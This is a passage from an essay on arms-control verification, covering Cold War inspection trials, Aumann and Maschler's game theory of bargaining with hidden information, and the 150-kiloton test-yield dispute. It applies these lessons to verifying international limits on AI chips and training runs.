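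Few people are available to do this work. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley that drew about 40 people, who wanted to build small demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts. The *AViD Workshop 2026* in May, which covered evidence about AI systems more broadly, drew more than 100. Cankaya also reported that China had essentially no researchers working on treaty verification.

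### A trial for a data centre

Most of these experiments test a device or a piece of software, but Field Test 34 tested whole inspections, in which inspectors had to reach a verdict while the host tried to mislead them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial audits and inspections of data centres, limited to the largest clusters and designed to protect trade secrets. A first trial could be much smaller than the ones it proposes.

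Suppose the organisers borrow ten servers with eight chips each and run 700 jobs of four hours. The host is honest in 300 jobs, and the other 400 are violations, 100 of each of four kinds. In the first three kinds, the host declares a training run as customer service, runs a different model from the one it declared, or hides extra work in idle moments. The fourth kind, the equivalent of the Hawk warhead, is a job that an independent attack team designs to pass every check. The tests would take about 12 days.

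These numbers depend on what the organisers need to learn. If inspectors make no false accusations in 300 honest jobs, the organisers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. That could still mean up to 100 false alarms in 10,000 checks. With 100 violations of one kind, a measured detection rate of 80 per cent is accurate to within about eight percentage points. CLOUD GAP had only 32 fake weapons, but software can produce hundreds of fakes.

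The organisers would record all the evidence once and ask every team for a verdict at each level of access, as ACDA did on paper with its weapons specialists:

| Access | What the inspectors get |
|---|---|
| 1 | A tour of the building and readings of power use |
| 2 | Also the volume and timing of network traffic |
| 3 | Also fingerprints of the traffic, and reruns of random samples that report only pass or fail |
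| 4 | Also the code and the job records |
| 5 | Everything, including the weights |

The fifth level, included for comparison, shows how well inspectors could do if the host kept no secrets. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The trial would show how much access that takes and what it costs.

To measure how much an inspection reveals, the host would list its secrets in advance, such as the size of the model, the training method and the names of customers. Observers would record which secrets came into view at each level of access, and the inspectors would write down what they had worked out. Data leaked through the verification equipment should be counted separately. If the equipment can send only 300 pass-or-fail verdicts a day, it leaks at most 300 bits a day, and stealing a one-terabyte model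 that way would take about 73 million years. The attack team should therefore look for ways around the official channel, such as a radio hidden in a network tap.

The assay results lead to two further rules. Inspectors should use their own taps, and their own computers for the reruns, once the host has examined them. The trial should also run in rounds so that the attackers can correct their mistakes, because inspectors' early successes in 1967 came mostly from the host's blunders. The last round gives the most reliable score.

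Uppsala University (2026) compares salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 for international arms inspectors with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. This gap might suggest that good inspection is unaffordable. The trial could check this by staffing half the teams with experts and half with people who have had a few weeks' training. In Field Test 34, the professional scientists caught no more cheating in the laboratory than the officers did, so who owned the instruments mattered more than the inspectors' skill. But some officers couldn't interpret unusual radiation readings, and experts would probably have done better.

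The trial would also have to move faster than CLOUD GAP. ACDA published the concept for Field Test 34 in March 1966 and the final report in January 1969. Uppsala University puts the cycle of change in AI at six to 24 months, so a report that took nearly three years would describe obsolete chips and models.

A trial on eighty chips can't show whether taps would keep up with the traffic of 10,000 chips, or whether a training run across a whole building looks different from one on a single server. Simulation could extend the results, as VISTA was meant to, if the organisers first checked the simulation's predictions against a second trial on a few thousand chips.

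After that, the two sides could test the system in each other's countries. An American team could bring its taps to a rack in China, and a Chinese team could do the same in the United States. Both racks would run a model whose weights are already public, so neither side would risk a valuable model. The two sides would still have to agree on who examines the taps, how the equipment crosses the border and what happens when a rerun doesn't match.

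## Planning negotiations when each side hides information

Joint trials and treaties both require the two sides to reach an agreement first. Negotiators have to make offers without knowing what the other side has, and each offer gives the other side a clue about what their own side has. In the mid-1960s, ACDA hired some of the best mathematicians and economists of the time to work on this problem.

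### The Mathematica contracts

Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn set up the consulting firm Mathematica in Princeton in the early 1960s. Morgenstern had written the founding book of game theory with John von Neumann. *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart 2005) describes how the firm came to work for ACDA. Its first project, in 1964, dealt with inspection, and Maschler, who showed the value of announcing an inspection plan, worked on it with the statistician Frank Anscombe. A larger project, begun in 1965, concerned the disarmament talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. O'Neill credits Herbert Scoville of ACDA with deciding to pay prominent theorists for such work.

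The Geneva group consisted of Kuhn, Maschler, Robert Aumann, Richard Stearns, John Harsanyi, Reinhard Selten, Gérard Debreu, Herbert Scarf and Jim Mayberry. Aumann, Debreu, Harsanyi and Selten later won the Nobel prize in economics.

ACDA wanted to know how a country should bargain over weapons. Aumann and Maschler noticed that the delegations met repeatedly and that neither side knew how many weapons the other had. The Soviets might learn something about American forces from any American proposal, and could use it in later rounds. The Economist's *War games* (2005) gives the example of an offer to scrap 100 missiles. If Moscow agreed quickly, it might have more missiles than the Americans had guessed, or it might only want them to think so.

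Some made-up numbers show how much a quick answer could reveal. Suppose American officials think the Soviets are equally likely to have 1,000 missiles or 2,000. A government with 2,000 would accept the offer at once 80 per cent of the time, and one with 1,000 only 40 per cent of the time. After a quick yes, the Americans should put the chance of 2,000 missiles at two in three, and after a refusal, at one in four. A Soviet negotiator who can do the same calculation might delay the answer.

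### Using a secret gives it away

Game theorists already had a theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same choices many times. Suppose two countries have an arms agreement and choose each month whether to keep it. Each gets 2 points if both keep it and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single month, a country scores more by cheating, whatever the other does. But if the game never ends, the other side responds to cheating by no longer cooperating. The cheat then gets 3 points once and 1 a month afterward, so it does better to keep the agreement and get 2 every month. Aumann later named this result the folk theorem, because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s and nobody knows who thought of it first.

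Countries can also lengthen their series of dealings by dividing one deal into consecutive parts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) traces this idea to Schelling, who suggested it in 1956. If each country has to scrap 100 missiles at once, a country that cheats keeps all 100, but if they scrap ten a month, it keeps ten it should have scrapped and loses the rest of the deal.

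All this assumes that both players know which game they are playing. Aumann and Maschler, and later Stearns, dropped that assumption, building on Harsanyi's work on players who don't know each other's interests. In their simplest model, one of two possible games is chosen at random, and only one side learns which. The two sides then play that game repeatedly. Both see every move, but the uninformed side doesn't learn the payoffs, and one side's gain is the other's loss. *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament* (Aumann, 2025) reprints the first report, which covers cases where the informed side can't profit from its secret, should disclose it, or should disclose part of it. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives short versions of these cases as tables of numbers, and it is easy to invent a negotiation that fits each one.

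#### Asking for what you need

Suppose a country needs a concession on either submarines or bombers. Each is equally likely, and only the country knows which it needs. In each round, the country asks for one and the other side simultaneously offers one. The country gains 1 if the request and the offer both match the concession it needs, and 0 otherwise.

| How the country asks | Average gain in the first round | Gain in each later round |
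|---|---|---|
| Always for the concession it needs | 1/2 | 0 |
| By tossing a coin each time | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A country that always asks for what it needs does well only in the first round. The other side then knows its secret and offers only the useless concession from then on, so the country averages 0.005 per round over 100 rounds. If it chooses its request by coin toss, it asks for the right thing half the time, the other side learns nothing from the requests, and the two match on the useful concession in a quarter of the rounds. The country can't do better than this in the long run, so its secret gives it no lasting advantage.

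#### Opening the harmless building

Now suppose the country has two radar stations and has hidden a secret device in one of them. In each round it opens one station, and at the same moment the other side sends its inspectors to one. The country loses 1 if it opens the station with the device and the inspectors go there.

The country should always open the harmless station. The other side soon works out where the device is but can't use that knowledge, so the country loses nothing. If the country instead tossed a coin to hide the location, it would lose an average of 1/4 per round. The result depends on the rule that inspectors can't demand to see the closed station, which real inspectors would ask to see.

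#### Telling the truth three times in four

In Renault's last example the informed side should reveal some of what it knows. Suppose a country has a new missile that is either accurate or inaccurate, with equal chances, and in each round it claims to have one or the other. The other side can believe the claim and prepare for that missile, which costs it 4 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. Or it can accuse the country of lying, which costs it 2 if the claim is true and gains it 2 if the claim is false. (It can also prepare for the opposite of the claim, but that never works out better.)

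| Chance that the claim is true | Other side's average loss if it believes | Other side's average loss if it accuses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |

The other side will choose whichever reply loses it less, so the country gains the smaller number in each row. It gains the most, 1 a round, when its claim is true three times in four. It gains nothing if it is always honest or if its claims carry no information.

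The country has to decide once, at the start, whether to lie, and then repeat the same claim in every round. If it decided afresh each time, it would make about 15 true claims and 5 false ones in 20 rounds. The odds in favour of the more common claim being true would be about 59,000 to 1, which would reveal the country's secret.

#### The general result

Let p be the probability the uninformed side assigns to one of the two possibilities, and let u(p) be the gain per round that the informed side can guarantee itself if it ignores its secret. In the game about concessions, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p is 1/2. In the game about missile claims, u(p) is 0 when p is 1/2 and 1 when p is 1/4 or 3/4.

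By letting its moves depend on its secret to a greater or lesser extent, the informed side can shift the other side's belief to new values, as long as these average out to the old one. In the missile game, it moves the belief from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4 with equal chances. The value of the long game is the best average it can reach in this way:

value at p = the largest possible λ₁u(p₁) + λ₂u(p₂) + …, where the λs are probabilities and λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … = p

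On a graph, this is the height at p of a string stretched over the top of the curve u. The informed side gains by revealing some information where u has a dip, and should reveal nothing where u has a hump.

The uninformed side can hold the informed side to this value. Each useful hint reduces the uninformed side's uncertainty, so its belief must eventually settle. From then on, the informed side is in effect playing as if it had no secret. Aumann summed this up for Hart: in the long run, "you cannot use information without revealing it".

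The phrase "in the long run" matters because real negotiations end. If both sides know there will be ten rounds, the country that needs a concession can choose by coin toss in the first nine and ask for what it really needs in the last, when the other side can no longer respond. It then averages 0.275 instead of 0.25. The advantage shrinks in longer talks, and over 100 rounds the country can average at most 0.35. A known deadline therefore gives negotiators a reason to keep their information hidden until the final meeting.

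The rule also depends on both sides seeing the moves. If the other side couldn't see which concession the country asked for, the country could ask for the right one every time and gain 1/2 every round, indefinitely. Aumann and Maschler's 1968 report covers this kind of case, in which each side receives only some signal about what happened. Sorin, who reviewed the collected reports, points out that keeping a secret then no longer requires leaving it unused.

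The Geneva talks were harder than any of these games because both sides had secrets. Aumann and Maschler found that an endless game of this kind may have no single value, meaning a payoff that one side can guarantee itself and the other can stop it from exceeding. Each side would like to stay quiet until the other has revealed all it is going to reveal. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir later showed that the values of games with a fixed number of rounds converge as the number of rounds grows.

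The last report dropped the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss. It showed that even when cooperation would be better for both, hidden information and the chance of cheating can rule it out. It also described how agreements can work. The informed side gives a signal that it has no reason to fake, the two sides sometimes settle a point by a lottery that neither can rig, and each threatens to punish a breach. For the lottery, each side could secretly write down heads or tails, and the outcome would depend on whether they matched.

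### Whether it reached the negotiators

There is no good evidence that any of this work changed what American diplomats did. The reports were hard to get. In 1978 Sorin found them cited by codes like "ACDA ST/80" in another paper's references, and needed a colleague to give him copies. Hart remembers enthusiasts passing round bootleg mimeographed copies. MIT Press published the reports only in 1995. ACDA's staff presumably had them, but O'Neill judged the work "too abstract to influence mainstream political analysis". Political scientists took up the approach again only in the late 1980s, when George Downs and David Rocke used simpler repeated games to study arms talks. As of 1990, O'Neill knew of no study that had compared game models of bargaining with real international negotiators.

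By the middle of 1969, American officials could already count Soviet missile silos almost exactly, so part of the problem of hidden information had gone away. The main remaining secrets were how accurate the missiles were and how many warheads they could carry. Kissinger's Verification Panel studied these with models of nuclear exchanges.

The influence may have been real but secret. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says Schelling's effect on the superpowers is hard to assess because military matters are classified. As a clue, it cites a 1993 award he received from the US National Academy of Sciences for research relevant to preventing nuclear war. The award shows that scientists admired his work, but not that governments followed it.

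Aumann thought game theory had mattered in the Cold War. He told Hart that a game-theoretic school, led by Kissinger and the strategist Herman Kahn, influenced President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. O'Neill gives evidence against this view. Donald Brennan, a strategist at Kahn's Hudson Institute, wrote in 1965 that the institute's reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, but that the pages about game theory could be counted on one hand. A 1971 survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government found two mathematicians.

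This disagreement is partly about what counts as game theory. Around 1960, game theorists warned that building fallout shelters could look like preparation for an attack, since a country that expects to strike first has the most reason to fear retaliation. Informal reasoning of this kind was common, but O'Neill is right that strategists hardly used game theory in the stricter sense of writing down a model and solving it. The Mathematica reports were game theory in this stricter sense, and they seem to have had less effect on policy than the informal reasoning.

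Historians have mostly studied game theory's wider role in Cold War thought. Erickson (2015), in *The World the Game Theorists Made*, argues that it gave social scientists, biologists and military strategists a common, flexible language. Weintraub (2016), in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, reviews that book along with *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, which Erickson wrote with five colleagues. According to Weintraub, Erickson sees game theory as a loose collection of metaphors, notations and techniques that people adapted to their own purposes, and thinks the arms control debates helped turn it from a branch of mathematics into a general way of studying self-interest and cooperation. The co-written book is more critical and describes a Cold War effort to replace judgement with rules that anyone, or any machine, could follow.

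This criticism only partly fits the Mathematica group. The theorists did look for rules, but one of their main findings was that there may be no single answer when both sides hide information. That finding is useful, though it would have disappointed a diplomat who wanted a formula.

Weintraub adds that historians usually describe how an institution worked rather than conclude that it "worked" or "didn't work". That is reasonable for them, but an agency that funds research from a small budget still has to ask whether the research helped.

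The reports have clearly been useful in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy calls them the foundation of the theory of repeated games with incomplete information, and gives the example of a firm that doesn't know its competitor's costs. Renault gives the example of traders who don't know what an asset will be worth. According to *Games with Incomplete Information* (2020), the same tools help to explain persuasion, where one party chooses what another gets to learn. As in the missile game, that party can reveal everything, nothing or a part. Mathematicians are still extending the theory. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) showed that when the players care about something other than their long-run average payoff, the string-over-the-curve formula still gives what the informed side can guarantee, but the game may have no value even if only one side has a secret.

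#### In defence of useless mathematics

Aumann has defended research like this. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), he said that all the effort to bring about peace had gone into resolving specific conflicts, and suggested that this should perhaps change. He also told Hart that he liked knot theory, the subject of his doctoral thesis in the 1950s, partly because it was "absolutely useless". Fifty years after the thesis, his grandson, a medical student, rang to ask him about it, because the DNA in a cell can become knotted and the type of knot can affect whether cancer develops.

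The theory was later applied to arms control. By the late 1980s, game theorists were using models with hidden information to study whether a government should reveal its arsenal, which was close to the question at Geneva. ACDA had hired Mathematica for the Geneva talks, and one lucky case doesn't show that the next piece of pure mathematics will be useful, but mathematics was a small part of ACDA's research budget.

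In a model by Joel Sobel, two aggressive governments each know their own strength and can choose to prove it. Suppose strength runs evenly from 0 to 100, and governments below 60 keep quiet. Others will then assume that a quiet government has a strength of about 30. A government at 59 would rather prove its strength than look like an easy target. The same reasoning then applies to a government at 58, and so on down, until no government keeps quiet. Both governments may be worse off, because one that learns it is stronger will attack. In another model, by Barry Nalebuff, secrecy does harm. The models therefore don't give a general answer about openness, but they show that governments may reveal a lot without wanting to once proof is possible.

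### What an AI agreement would give away

A state or company that accepts checks on its AI work will reveal some of its secrets. A check that proves compliance to a rival may also help that rival attack or overtake the one being checked, which political scientists call the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement needs enough access to catch the violations that matter, without exposing secrets worth more than the agreement. If no such level of access exists, two governments may both want a limit and still be right to refuse it. In the 1967 trial with real and fake warheads, using X-rays caught more fakes but exposed far more secrets.

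The secrets involved in AI are not all alike:

| What checks could reveal | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| The number and location of chips | Judge how far ahead or behind it is, and pick targets |
| The dates of training runs | Guess when a stronger model will appear |
| Training methods | Use them at once on its own chips |
| Model weights | Run the model |

Training methods may be the hardest information to share, because a rival can use them to build better AI, whereas learning where a missile is doesn't give a government a better missile. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a rival that copied a year's improvements could do with 100,000 chips what would otherwise take 300,000. Leaking weights would be worse, but inspectors can do a lot of useful checking without seeing them.

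Declaring a large data centre is much like opening the harmless radar station. Satellites can probably find the centre anyway, so the owner gives up little by admitting that it exists. A rival would gain more from learning the exact number of chips inside, and more still from learning where small sites are.

Aumann's rule applies only partly to methods. A developer that uses a new method in a public product reveals some of it, because competitors can study the product's speed, price and answers. A developer that runs its best model only internally, perhaps to speed up its research, can use its method without revealing it, like the country whose requests nobody can see. Checks inside the data centre would end that privacy, and the developer furthest ahead has the most to lose. This is a good reason to expect governments to accept chip counts long before they accept code inspections.

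The theory also assumes that the secret stays the same throughout the talks, but AI developers' secrets change from month to month and go out of date quickly. Inspectors could therefore wait a year before opening sealed records, by which time the methods in them would be worth much less, although the delay would make it even harder to stop a forbidden project in time.

Another difference is that Aumann and Maschler's informed player knew its own arsenal. Governments may not know what their AI companies have, because some owners of the chips that Epoch AI could not trace may not have told their own governments about them either. An American or Chinese delegation would have to collect information from companies that hide it from each other as well as from foreigners. A company that fears its government will pass its figures to a competitor has a reason to be vague.

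#### Bargaining through a machine

In 1985 John Kettelle suggested a way for negotiators to look for a deal without revealing their limits to each other. Each side would tell a computer the worst deal it would accept, and the computer would announce only whether a compromise was possible. Modern private computing could do this without either side having to trust the computer's owner.

O'Neill objected that Kettelle had not asked whether the two sides would be honest with the machine, and that objection still applies. Suppose one country could accept any cap on AI chips of at least 200,000, and its rival could accept any cap up to 300,000. Any cap between those numbers would suit both. But if the first claims it needs at least 260,000 and the second claims it can't go above 240,000, the computer will wrongly report that no deal is possible, even if encryption keeps their answers private.

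Kuhn proposed another method, in which each side divides its weapons into piles and the other side chooses which pile it must destroy. Neither has to say how much it values any weapon, and a side that ends up weaker can only blame the way it made the piles. O'Neill liked the idea but doubted that it works when weapons depend on each other in battle. Chips of the same type are more interchangeable than missiles and submarines, so a country could divide its AI clusters into ten groups and let its rival choose one to shut down. But the rival would have to know what was in each group, which brings back the problem of declarations.

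#### Proofs that disclose less

Cryptographers have a more general tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without showing them the data behind it. A developer could seal a log of its computing and prove that the entries add up to fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the individual jobs. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it describes, so the method is better suited to checking a log's total than a whole training run.

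The proof shows that the sum is right, but somebody still has to check that the log is complete. That would require hardware, such as chips that count their own operations and sign the total, and inspectors who know they have found all the chips. A Chinese company might reasonably wonder whether an American chip that reports its operation count also reports other things, and American officials would have the same doubt about Chinese chips. Each side would therefore need to examine the device, which would expose the device's design instead of the owner's work. This seems better, since a simple counter doesn't have to contain valuable secrets.

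Each yes-or-no answer reveals some information, and enough of them can reveal a secret total. Suppose inspectors may ask a trusted device whether a country has more than a certain number of chips, choosing a new number each time. If the country has fewer than a million, ten questions narrow the total to a range of about 1,000, and twenty reveal it exactly. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance. If the only question is whether the country is above a limit of 500,000, inspectors can ask it every month and learn little more than whether the country is complying.

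Rounding has a similar effect. If the violation that matters needs about 32,000 chips, a national total rounded to the nearest 10,000 is precise enough, because it can hide no more than 5,000. But if the country rounds each site's figure the same way, 20 sites could together hide up to 100,000 chips. The device should add up the exact figures privately and round only the total.

Adding random errors to the answers would be less safe. The country with the new missile kept its secret only because it chose its claim once and repeated it. If a device added a new random error to its count every month, a rival could average the errors away over time, so the device would have to keep the same error until the count changed.

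If proofs like these become easy to produce, countries will find it harder to refuse checks. A government can now refuse inspection on the grounds that it would expose trade secrets, which is often true. Once it could prove compliance and reveal almost nothing else, other governments would suspect a violation if it refused, much as the governments Sobel describes take silence as a sign of weakness.

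## Judging ambiguous evidence of a violation

Inspectors are more likely to find ambiguous evidence of a violation than clear proof. A seismograph reading may look a little high, a few chips may be missing, or a government may refuse a visit. Whether this adds up to cheating depends on how reliable the evidence is and on what statisticians call the prior, which is how likely cheating seemed before the evidence came in.

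### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 suspicious cases are real violations, a prior of 5 per cent. A test catches 90 per cent of violations and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of honest cases. It flags 45 of the 50 violations, but also 95 of the 950 honest cases. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, come from real violations.

The same test means very different things to people who start with different priors:

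| Chance of cheating before the test | Chance after an alarm | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 97% | 31% |

An analyst who starts out thinking there is an 80 per cent chance of cheating still puts it at 31 per cent after a clean result. An analyst who starts at 5 per cent puts it at about the same level after an alarm. The two can agree on every number about the test and still disagree about what to do.

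An alarm from this test multiplies the odds of cheating by nine, because a violator is nine times as likely as an honest party to set it off. If the chance of cheating was 5 per cent before any alarm, two alarms raise it to 81 per cent, but only if they are independent. If a badly set instrument caused the first alarm, it will probably cause the second one too.

Cutting false alarms can do more to make an alarm reliable than catching more violations. If 5 per cent of cases are violations, a test that caught only 60 per cent of them but gave false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases would make an alarm 76 per cent likely to be real, though it would miss four violations in ten.

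#### Where the priors came from

Cold War analysts had little history from which to estimate the prior probability of a violation. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems, all of which inspectors or sensors detected. That is too few to give a reliable rate, and the count would miss any successful cheating. Analysts therefore relied on their views of Soviet motives.

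The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, compares a treaty to a promise by two countries to stay on their own sides of a frozen river. Someone finds marks on the ice that could be footprints. They probably aren't if the ice is thin, the water is deep and there is nothing worth having on the other side, but they may well be if the ice is thick and there is something valuable across the river. The judgment therefore depends partly on what one thinks the other country wants.

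Military planners also assumed the worst because neither side knew what the other intended, so each planned for what the other could do (Shearer, 1985, *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*). This makes sense for deciding how many missiles to keep in reserve, but it is a poor way to judge whether a government has broken an agreement, since almost any government could cheat.

Shearer also lists events that had made Americans suspicious, including deaths from anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and "yellow rain", an alleged chemical weapon in Southeast Asia. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet military had caused the anthrax outbreak, but the biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists identified the yellow spots as bee droppings. An analyst who generally believed that the Soviets cheated would have accepted both accusations.

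### The 150-kiloton dispute

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. For more than a decade, American officials and scientists argued about whether Soviet tests were over the limit, and most of the argument was about one correction to a formula.

#### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismographs thousands of kilometres away record them. Seismologists turn the first waves to arrive into a magnitude:

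magnitude = log(A/T) + B

Here A is the size of the ground movement in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. The logarithm is base ten, so an increase of 1 in magnitude means ten times as much movement.

They then need a formula that links magnitude to explosive power, or yield. They get it by plotting explosions of known yield and fitting a line:

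magnitude = a + b × log(yield in kilotons)

The United States knew the yields of its own tests and of some French ones, but the Soviets had announced very few of theirs. American analysts therefore estimated a and b mostly from explosions at the Nevada test site.

Nevada turned out to be unusual because the rock deep below it is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits waves well. An explosion there produces a larger magnitude than an equal one in Nevada, so the Nevada formula overstates its yield.

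The size of the error is easiest to see in an explosion whose yield the Soviets announced. In 1968 they set off 25 kilotons in a salt deposit at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea, as part of a programme of peaceful nuclear explosions. Sykes calculated its magnitude as 5.53 in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (1991). A 1981 formula for well-contained Nevada explosions has a = 3.92 and b = 0.81, so the logarithm of the yield is (5.53 − 3.92)/0.81 = 1.99 and the yield is 97 kilotons. Sykes's own formula for Azgir has a = 4.456 and b = 0.787, which gives a logarithm of 1.36 and a yield of 23 kilotons.

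| Explosion | Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by Sykes's formula for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azgir, 1968, announced as 25 kilotons | 5.53 | 97 kilotons | 23 kilotons |
| A test of exactly 150 kilotons in eastern Kazakhstan | 6.20 | about 650 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

Sykes used the Azgir explosion to fit his formula, so the close match in the first row is partly a result of the fitting. The evidence is better near the treaty limit. When he fitted the line without the yields that Soviet scientists published in 1989 for tests in Kazakhstan, it still agreed closely with those yields.

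The second row shows that a legal test could look like a large violation. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, people who believed the Soviets were cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons. Sykes and Inés Cifuentes estimated that the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 were close to 150 kilotons.

#### The finding of a "likely violation"

American officials knew about the problem and subtracted a correction for it, but it was unclear how large the correction should be. Changing it by a tenth of a magnitude unit changes the estimated yield by about a third, so a test estimated at 200 kilotons with a correction of 0.25 would be estimated at 150 with a correction of 0.35.

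Seismologists could estimate the correction without visiting the Soviet Union, because some waves travel along the Earth's surface and mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada. They compared these waves with deep waves at both test sites and found a difference of 0.3 to 0.4. Heat measurements in the western United States supported the explanation. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, in the decade before 1988 government-supported panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times.

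Each increase made past Soviet tests look smaller, but the accusation remained. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact. In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The administration presumably also used secret intelligence, but a Defense Intelligence Agency review panel considered seismic evidence the most reliable basis for estimating yields.

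The number of suspicious tests made the case look stronger than it was. Ten independent alarms from the test in the first example would turn a prior of 5 per cent into odds of more than 180 million to one in favour of cheating. But a correction that is too small inflates the estimated yield of every Soviet test, so ten alarms may be hardly stronger evidence than one.

Even with the right correction, some legal tests would appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. A government testing at exactly 150 kilotons should expect half its tests to measure above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150, depending on the method. When analysts measured American tests in the same way, about as many had estimates above the limit.

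Seismologists describe the scatter with a factor of uncertainty. A factor of 2 means the true yield is between half and twice the estimate 95 per cent of the time. The next table assumes the scatter is random and every test is exactly at the limit.

| Factor of uncertainty | Chance that one legal test measures above 190 kilotons | Chance that at least one of 20 legal tests measures above 225 |
|---|---|---|
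| 2 | 25% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 37% |
| 1.3 | 4% | 2% |

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested judging tests as the police judge speeding. An officer with a radar gun stops a driver doing 65 in a 55 mph zone, but not one doing 58. By that standard, only an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons would make a violation likely. The treaty's negotiators had already agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them.

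#### Misreading the uncertainty

A Pentagon official told senators in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" be as high as 300. Despite how this sounded, the Soviets could not safely test at twice the limit if the measurement errors were random. A 300-kiloton test would have less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. The chance that every test would do so is about 1 in 1,600 for two tests and about 1 in 64,000 for three.

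Random error gives a cheat very little protection, because a 300-kiloton test is as likely to be estimated at 450 kilotons as at 200. A systematic error in the correction would help a cheat only if it made Soviet tests look too small and the Soviets knew it.

The standard of proof also became stricter. In 1974 American officials had accepted an uncertainty factor of 2, or about 2.5 under the later definition. By 1987 the administration wanted 1.3, the accuracy claimed for the cable measurements it preferred to make at the test site. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people suspected the standard had been chosen to fit the method. Seismology could reach the same accuracy at large yields if both sides first measured a few explosions at the Soviet site independently.

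Such suspicions were common and sometimes justified. SIPRI quotes Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in SALT I, who wrote that Nixon had told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on multiple warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. SIPRI doesn't claim that all doubts about verification were excuses, and doubts about Soviet yields were reasonable at first, when few people understood the geology.

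#### Judging the Soviets by their behaviour

Some accusers pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan became noticeably bigger about two years after the treaty was signed. They argued that if the Soviets had been testing at the limit before, they must now be over it. But nobody had shown that the earlier tests were at the limit. Yields had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviets may have moved some of their larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site.

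In July 1987, however, the Soviets invited American scientists to measure explosions at their test site in Kazakhstan, which suggested that they had not been cheating. The measurements would correct the estimates for old tests as well as new ones, so a government that had been cheating for a decade would have been helping to expose its own violations. Governments sometimes make offers that they expect the other side to refuse, but the Soviets went through with this one.

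In the joint experiment of 1988, both sides measured the Soviet explosion on site, but both governments kept the official results secret. Sykes cites a New York Times report that the American measurement was 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122, close to what he expected from the seismic waves using his correction. The Nevada formula would have put an explosion of that size at about 500 kilotons.

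One legal test, which the Soviets knew the Americans would measure, isn't direct evidence about earlier tests. But it does support the calibration, which seismologists could apply to recordings they already had. Sykes found five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 with estimated yields above 150 kilotons, the largest at 170. He concluded that all the tests were consistent with the treaty. He couldn't rule out a violation of 10 per cent or less, but he could confidently identify a much larger one. A Soviet test in July 1973, before the limit took effect, had an estimated yield of 193 kilotons.

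Analysts also used the tests to estimate the power of Soviet warheads, so the overestimates carried over to those figures. Sykes (1987) argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that the warhead estimates were generally too high and that complying with the treaty had held back Soviet warhead development. An error in the correction had therefore made the Soviets look less honest and better armed than they were.

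### Iklé's question

In 1961, the RAND analyst Fred Iklé asked what would happen if good evidence showed that the Soviets were cheating. His Foreign Affairs article *After Detection – What?* argued that the risk of discovery alone does not deter a government. The government also has to fear losing more from the other side's reaction than it would gain by cheating.

Iklé doubted that world opinion would be much of a penalty, because the violator could dispute the evidence and the public would lose interest. The injured government might not react strongly either, because its leaders might have staked their reputations on the treaty, voters might not want to pay for new weapons, and allies might disagree about what had happened. One of his examples was Britain's slow reaction to German rearmament in the 1930s.

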